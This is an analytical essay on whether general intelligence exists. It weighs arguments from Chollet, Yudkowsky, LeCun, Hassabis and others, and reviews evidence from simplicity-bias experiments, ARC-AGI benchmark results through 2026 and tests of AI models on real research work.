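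Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree little about whether general intelligence exists. Both treat it as a matter of degree and give more weight to the ability to learn than to what a system already knows. Chollet even says machines could generalize better than people, or over a wider range of tasks, since he sees no reason to assume human efficiency is an upper limit.

Chollet and Yudkowsky do disagree about how to measure intelligence. Yudkowsky recommends a measure called universal intelligence. Chollet calls it "conceptually unsound" as a goal because someone has to choose which tasks matter, and he chooses human ones. Chollet has the better case, since Leike and Hutter showed that scores on the universal measure depend on an arbitrary choice of machine.

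Chollet does not explain why people learn so much more than chimpanzees, which is the question Yudkowsky began with. Chollet's tests assume innate knowledge of objects, agents, small numbers and basic geometry, which he says other primates largely share. The human advantage must therefore come mostly from something else, such as the brain's strategies for turning experience into skill. Chollet says that these strategies "are intelligence", which leaves them unexplained.

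Chollet's more recent statements are closer still to Yudkowsky's view. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that humans developed intelligence because the world keeps changing, so nobody can train for everything in advance. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports a 2025 talk in which he argued that the focus on ever-larger models had blurred the distinction between memorized skill and true general intelligence. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation adds that domain knowledge does not limit human reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with the 2017 claim that humans are specialized in being human. In September 2026, after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did well on the foundation's newest test, Chollet said that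 progress was twice as fast as he had predicted. He also moved his AGI forecast to an earlier date, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

Chollet may still expect less from superhuman intelligence than Yudkowsky does. Alex Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, quotes a post in which Chollet compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. On this view, intelligence converts experience into skill, and there is a best possible rate of conversion. By Towell's account, Chollet thinks humans are already close to that rate and can get most of a machine's advantages in speed and memory from external tools.

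The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't "guarantee" human weakness on problems that evolution did not test, as Towell objects, because those weaknesses could all lie among patternless problems that never come up. His example of AlphaFold is more convincing. Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins succeeded where people with supercomputers had failed for decades. Towell thinks this is because nobody can consider thousands of interacting parts at once, even with notes. Speed alone could also give a machine a large practical advantage.

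### LeCun and Hassabis

The same dispute arose again in December 2025 between two leading AI researchers. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports. He argued that humans only seem general to themselves. For example, he said they "suck" at chess because they can't remember enough possible lines of play.

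Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the problems it learns. But he called brains and large AI models approximate Turing machines, or computers that can run any program, and said that such a system could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also found it impressive that a species evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, even though people play it imperfectly.

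LeCun also supported his view by counting the possible functions of visual input. The optic nerve has about a million fibers. If each fiber is on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible inputs, and 2^(2^1,000,000) functions that answer yes or no to each input. A brain can represent only a tiny share of these functions.

The same is true of anything else. Storing a typical function of this kind takes one bit for each input, and the number of inputs is 301,030 digits long. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. If a complete description of a brain took 10^16 bits, the brain could represent at most 2^(10^16) of these functions, and a machine a billion times larger would still cover almost none of them. By this standard, a chimpanzee, a human and a superintelligence are all extremely narrow.

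LeCun's count gives every function equal weight, as the theorem does. Almost all of these functions are random tables, in which the answer for one image doesn't help predict the answer for an image that differs by a single dot. But for questions such as whether there is a face ahead, similar images usually have the same answer. Yudkowsky's low-entropy reply therefore applies here too, and shows that nearly all the missing functions are useless, though some could still be orderly and valuable.

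Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet. An ordinary laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, and nobody would call it generally intelligent for that reason. Being able to run any program is different from being able to work out the right one from data, as pseudorandom sequences show.

### Specialists and generalists

LeCun and three colleagues later made a stronger argument, from limited resources, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that if a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at them. They present this as a restatement of the no-free-lunch theorem, but it is a separate claim, because the theorem doesn't involve energy and would hold even for a learner with unlimited computing power.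 The low-entropy reply is not enough to answer this argument, since resources are limited in an orderly world too.

The argument depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose each of 100 tasks takes 10 units of effort to learn, and 9 of those units go into something all the tasks share. A hundred specialists need 1,000 units between them, while one generalist needs only 109 because it learns the shared part once. If the tasks share nothing, the generalist also needs 1,000. Even when the tasks do overlap this much, a specialist that spent all 109 units on one task might beat the generalist at it. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. When tasks compete for a model's capacity, training on one can make the model worse at another, which is called negative transfer.

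AlphaFold is their main example of a successful specialist. They expect an AI that also had to fold laundry to be worse at folding proteins, unless it contained a part specialized for proteins. But under Yudkowsky's definition, a machine that can pass each problem to the right specialist inside it, and train a new one when necessary, is still general.

They also argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player ever, is not objectively good at chess, because a program that plays much better is easy to write. Believers in general intelligence had already accepted such facts. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who grants that bats, calculators and chess programs outperform people in narrow domains. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions.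 A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. That computers beat Carlsen shows a limit on how well people play chess, not on how many things they can learn. Puzzles in four dimensions are better evidence against human generality, because people can hardly do them at all.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. They consider Chollet's definition the closest to their own, but they think "general in a limited sense" is a contradiction in terms. By Yudkowsky's definition, their proposed system would be more general than a human.

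They answer that the name matters, because researchers who believe humans are general may aim only to imitate them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the related point that the strictness of Chollet's own definition is a choice and affects which systems count as AGI.

The factual disagreement is about how much extra effort breadth requires. If real tasks overlap heavily, one learner can master many of them with little more effort than a few would take, but if they overlap only slightly, separate specialists are usually the better choice. Human versatility suggests a large overlap, as Yudkowsky argues. But people invented shipbuilding, chess and calculus, so these tasks suit human minds. Chollet finds the same bias in intelligence tests, which include only tasks that humans can perform.

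## What experiments on learning machines show

### Whether unrelated data share structure

Unlike chess, which people may have shaped to suit their own minds, flight delays were not designed to suit a neural network. If one kind of network can learn to predict flight delays, advertising clicks and the contents of photographs, those data must share some structure that the network can use. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* to answer the no-free-lunch objection directly. Their models are old (the most advanced is GPT-3, from 2020), but the results concern the data as much as the models.

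Goldblum and colleagues first measured how far a trained network can compress a dataset's labels. If a table has 100,000 rows, each with one of two equally common labels, listing the labels takes 100,000 bits. With a network that always gives the right label a probability of 0.9, about 15,000 bits are enough, because the list only has to correct the network's predictions. Decoding the list also requires the network, so its size counts too. The researchers kept the network small by training only 250 to 2,000 adjustable numbers and rounding them. The program code added about 2.5 kilobytes.

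For most of the tables Goldblum and colleagues tried, the total was well below the length of the plain list. The same was true of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs. This almost never happens with random labels. The researchers prove that on a large enough set of random labels, no classifier of limited size is likely to do appreciably better than guessing.

This evidence helps address the problem that pseudorandom data posed for Yudkowsky's reply. An ordinary network found a short description of these labels after ordinary training, so a real learner can use their simplicity, unlike that of pseudorandom data.

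Goldblum and colleagues then tested convolutional networks on a kind of data the networks weren't designed for. Convolutional networks are built for images and detect local patterns that can appear anywhere in a picture. The researchers turned each row of a table into an image with one pixel per column, so neighbouring pixels were unrelated. The tables covered subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, and the networks still predicted the labels well.

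To explain this, they used a bound on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. The bound rises with the length of the model's shortest description and falls with the number of examples. For a model that takes 2,000 bits to describe and has seen 100,000 examples, it allows a gap of about 8 percentage points. On the tables, the bound came close to the measured error, so a preference for simple solutions explains most of the networks' success. A network designed for tables might still do better. Each network learned one table from scratch, so the experiment shows that a single learning method suits many fields. It didn't test whether learning about clicks helps with flights.

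Language models are also biased toward simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it, much as in Solomonoff induction. Larger versions of GPT-3 gave the simple sequences higher probabilities than smaller versions did.

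GPT-3 could have picked up this preference from its training text. But GPT-2, an earlier model, also showed it when tested with random parameters and no training. It produced ten-symbol strings that repeat a short block, such as 0101010101, far more often than chance would. Training made the preference stronger, but some of it comes from the design of the network. Wolpert would correctly call that a prior. Yudkowsky only needs it to be a prior that suits many real problems at once, which the experiments with tables and photographs support. Repetition is a very basic kind of simplicity, though, so this result is little evidence about harder patterns.

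A defender of the objection could answer that people do the specializing, by choosing a suitable network for each problem. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that a machine could choose instead. Suppose it tries 100 million models on 20,000 held-out examples and keeps the best. With 99% probability, that model's error on new data will exceed its error on the held-out examples by less than 2.4 percentage points. (The paper gives 3.4 points, which is the result of its formula for 10,000 examples.) The gap is small even with so many models because the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models.

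This is a calculation, not an experiment, and nobody would train 100 million models for one problem. The guarantee covers only the gap between the two errors. It would also hold for random labels, where the selected model would be wrong about half the time on new data. Automatic selection therefore works only if at least one candidate suits the problem.

Goldblum and colleagues also ran a small experiment of this kind with two image networks. GoogLeNet does well on small datasets and the larger ViT-B/16 on large ones. They averaged the two networks' outputs and added a penalty for relying on the larger one. The combination did well on both sizes of dataset without anyone having to choose a network by hand.

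### One learner or many specialists

That combined learner consists of two networks and a rule for weighting them, and perhaps every apparently general learner is a similar bundle of specialists. In *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, DragonGod suggests the human brain is one. Damage to one region can leave an adult unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognize objects, and a very rare condition has the opposite effect. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. DragonGod takes these findings as evidence against a general algorithm even for perception.

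But DragonGod also mentions that in people born blind, the visual cortex takes on other tasks, such as reading Braille. The brain's specialized regions seem to be partly products of learning, and a brain that can develop new ones is general in some way.

Yudkowsky's definition allows a general intelligence to be a bundle of specialized systems, as long as the bundle can add new domains and combine what its parts have learned. A program containing AlphaGo, a face recognizer and a route planner would still handle only the three domains their designers chose. A good test would therefore present problems that the designers did not anticipate.

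### Chollet's test

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, as such a test. Each task shows about three to five pairs of small coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. In one task, each row of a three-by-three grid contains a single grey cell, whose position determines the colour of the whole row in the answer. The rules draw on the basic knowledge of objects, numbers and geometry that Chollet considers innate, so language and schooling should not matter.

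*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) traces how ARC changed from version to version. Most tasks in ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, take only one or two steps of reasoning, and a program could solve many of them by trying huge numbers of rules. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the grids, but its tasks take several steps, each depending on the result of the last. It also includes symbols whose meaning the solver must infer, and rules that change with context.

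ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games that have no instructions or stated goal. A player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number taken by people seeing the game for the first time (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

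The table combines their figures with the December 2026 results that Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports.

| Version | Average person | Earlier scores | Best scores in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77% | Under 20% until 2024 | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 60% | 24% (2025 contest winner) | 91% (2026 contest winner) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Baseline set at 100% | 0.5% in March 2026, 8% in July | 81% in the standard setup, 100% with an adapter |

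Machines now solve nearly all ARC-AGI-1 tasks and beat the average person on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, although panels of people can solve every ARC-AGI-2 task between them. Vahdati and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 cost about $4,500 per ARC-AGI-1 task, while a year later GPT-5.2 cost about $12, largely because it made fewer attempts in parallel.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup and 100% with an adapter, which changes the software around the model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score in the standard setup, 81.2%. In that setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. Human players remember their reasoning between moves, so the adapter arguably makes the comparison with people fairer.

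Other software can make even more difference. Zeng and colleagues built a system called Schema, which has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. On the public games, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13% to 95% without changing the model. They reran the games with low scores at a higher setting and kept the better result. People supplied the strategy in this case, but by September GPT-6 Astra was recording game rules in a logical shorthand it had developed itself, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

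*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that scored 87% on ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on ARC-AGI-3 with an openly available model and no internet access. The system used the same method for every ARC-AGI-3 game. It tested guesses about the rules with a few actions at a time, then recorded in files which guesses had held up and which had failed. This method worked across many unfamiliar games, though they all came from the same family. Frieder credits many complementary choices and no single component, which seems at first to favour the bundle theory. But most of these components make the model smaller or faster, or help it keep track of its work, and none is a specialist in one kind of game.

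### Whether the rules can be reused

A model that produces a correct grid may still be unable to do anything else with the rule. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) therefore set five further tests for each of 400 ARC-AGI-1 tasks. A model had to write a program for the rule, tell valid examples from faulty ones, invent a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an answer to a possible starting grid.

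The three proprietary models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 84–89% of the original tasks. All five models in the study scored much lower, 21–58%, on a combined measure that required passing all five tests. The ranking also changed. Kimi K2.5, an open model, trailed Claude by 24 percentage points on the original tasks but matched it on the combined measure. On 50 new tasks, which no model could have seen in training, the combined scores were only 1–8%.

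These drops look worse than they are, because a model with an 85% chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass all five only 44% of the time. Beger and colleagues checked for this effect on 20 tasks where GPT-5.4 had already passed every test. Five different tests exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, and five repeats of a single test did so in 20.2%. So most of the failures on these tasks came from unreliability that repeating one test would also have revealed.

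Each test also began in a fresh context, so the model had to infer the rule again from the demonstrations. Models sometimes wrote a correct program for a rule and then broke the rule in another test, but the context for that test did not include the program. A person who had worked out the rule once would normally remember it.

Beger and colleagues also didn't measure how many people would pass all five tests, one of which requires writing a Python program. For the new tasks, they only checked that at least one of two or three team members could produce the correct grid. They also ran most of the models at low reasoning effort. Their study gives good reason to doubt that a model with a high ARC score understands each rule well, but it doesn't show that the models fail to learn the rules at all.

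### Skill after vast training

GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. This looks like the fast learning that Chollet wanted to measure. It is good evidence that a machine can learn unfamiliar environments from little experience, and therefore that this kind of generality is possible.

But his measure also takes prior knowledge and training into account, since developers can use them to "buy" skill, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* puts it. Vahdati and colleagues note that the 2025 contest winners needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2, while the average person scores 60% without practising on any. Keeping the test tasks secret stops a model from memorizing the answers, but developers can still train it on large numbers of similar puzzles.

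It is hard to say what a fair comparison would be, because people also come to the puzzles with years of experience handling objects and with brains that evolution shaped over a far longer time. If a model's training corresponds to evolution, only its experience within the game should count, and Astra is more efficient than most people. If the training corresponds to a person's lifetime of learning, Astra may be far less efficient. The ARC-AGI-3 score can't settle this because it counts only actions within the game.

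Some much smaller systems can solve ARC puzzles with far less training. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network trained from scratch for an hour and a half on a single graphics card, using only ARC puzzles. Another system, CompressARC, has just 76,000 parameters and solves 20–34% of ARC-AGI-1 by searching for short descriptions of each puzzle. This is a practical method similar to the simplest-rule learner that Lattimore and Hutter studied, and it shows that a preference for simplicity can solve some puzzles without much data. But Vakde's network got only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, and neither system learns anything except ARC puzzles. The ARC results do not include a system that clearly combines the breadth of the large models with the low training requirements of the small ones.

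A need for vast training would lower a system's rating under Yudkowsky's 2008 formula, which counted resources, but it does not make the system less general under his later definition.

### How general current systems are in use

The most capable models now work in very different fields. Faisal reports that Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, while working with Claude, whose Fable 5.2 version also leads the standard ARC-AGI-3 ranking. Critics of the term "general intelligence" can still point out that the models are better at some things than others. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on an index of mathematical ability but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in programming.

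Ordinary work is a harder test, because nobody can check the results automatically. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, welcomed Astra's ARC results but expected the model to have many problems with open-ended tasks. The research group Epoch AI has tested models on such tasks from its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye describe assignments such as graphic design and planning research projects, which they judged by the standards they apply to human staff. The models had to gather the background information and use the necessary tools themselves.

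*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives the November results for six models. None met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

These results are evidence about how general the models are, not about whether generality is possible. A system that meets most of the requirements of several unrelated jobs has already learned many domains, even if it does none of the jobs well enough to replace an employee. The 17-point gap between two models with similar benchmark scores also suggests that benchmarks miss much of what real work requires.

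The models had similar weaknesses across research tasks. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. Yudkowsky's view of tasks would suggest that judging one's own work is a subproblem many jobs share. If so, getting better at it should raise scores on all of those jobs. The ARC Prize Foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-4, will also address the lack of new ideas. It is planned for early 2027 and will contain tasks that known ideas cannot solve.
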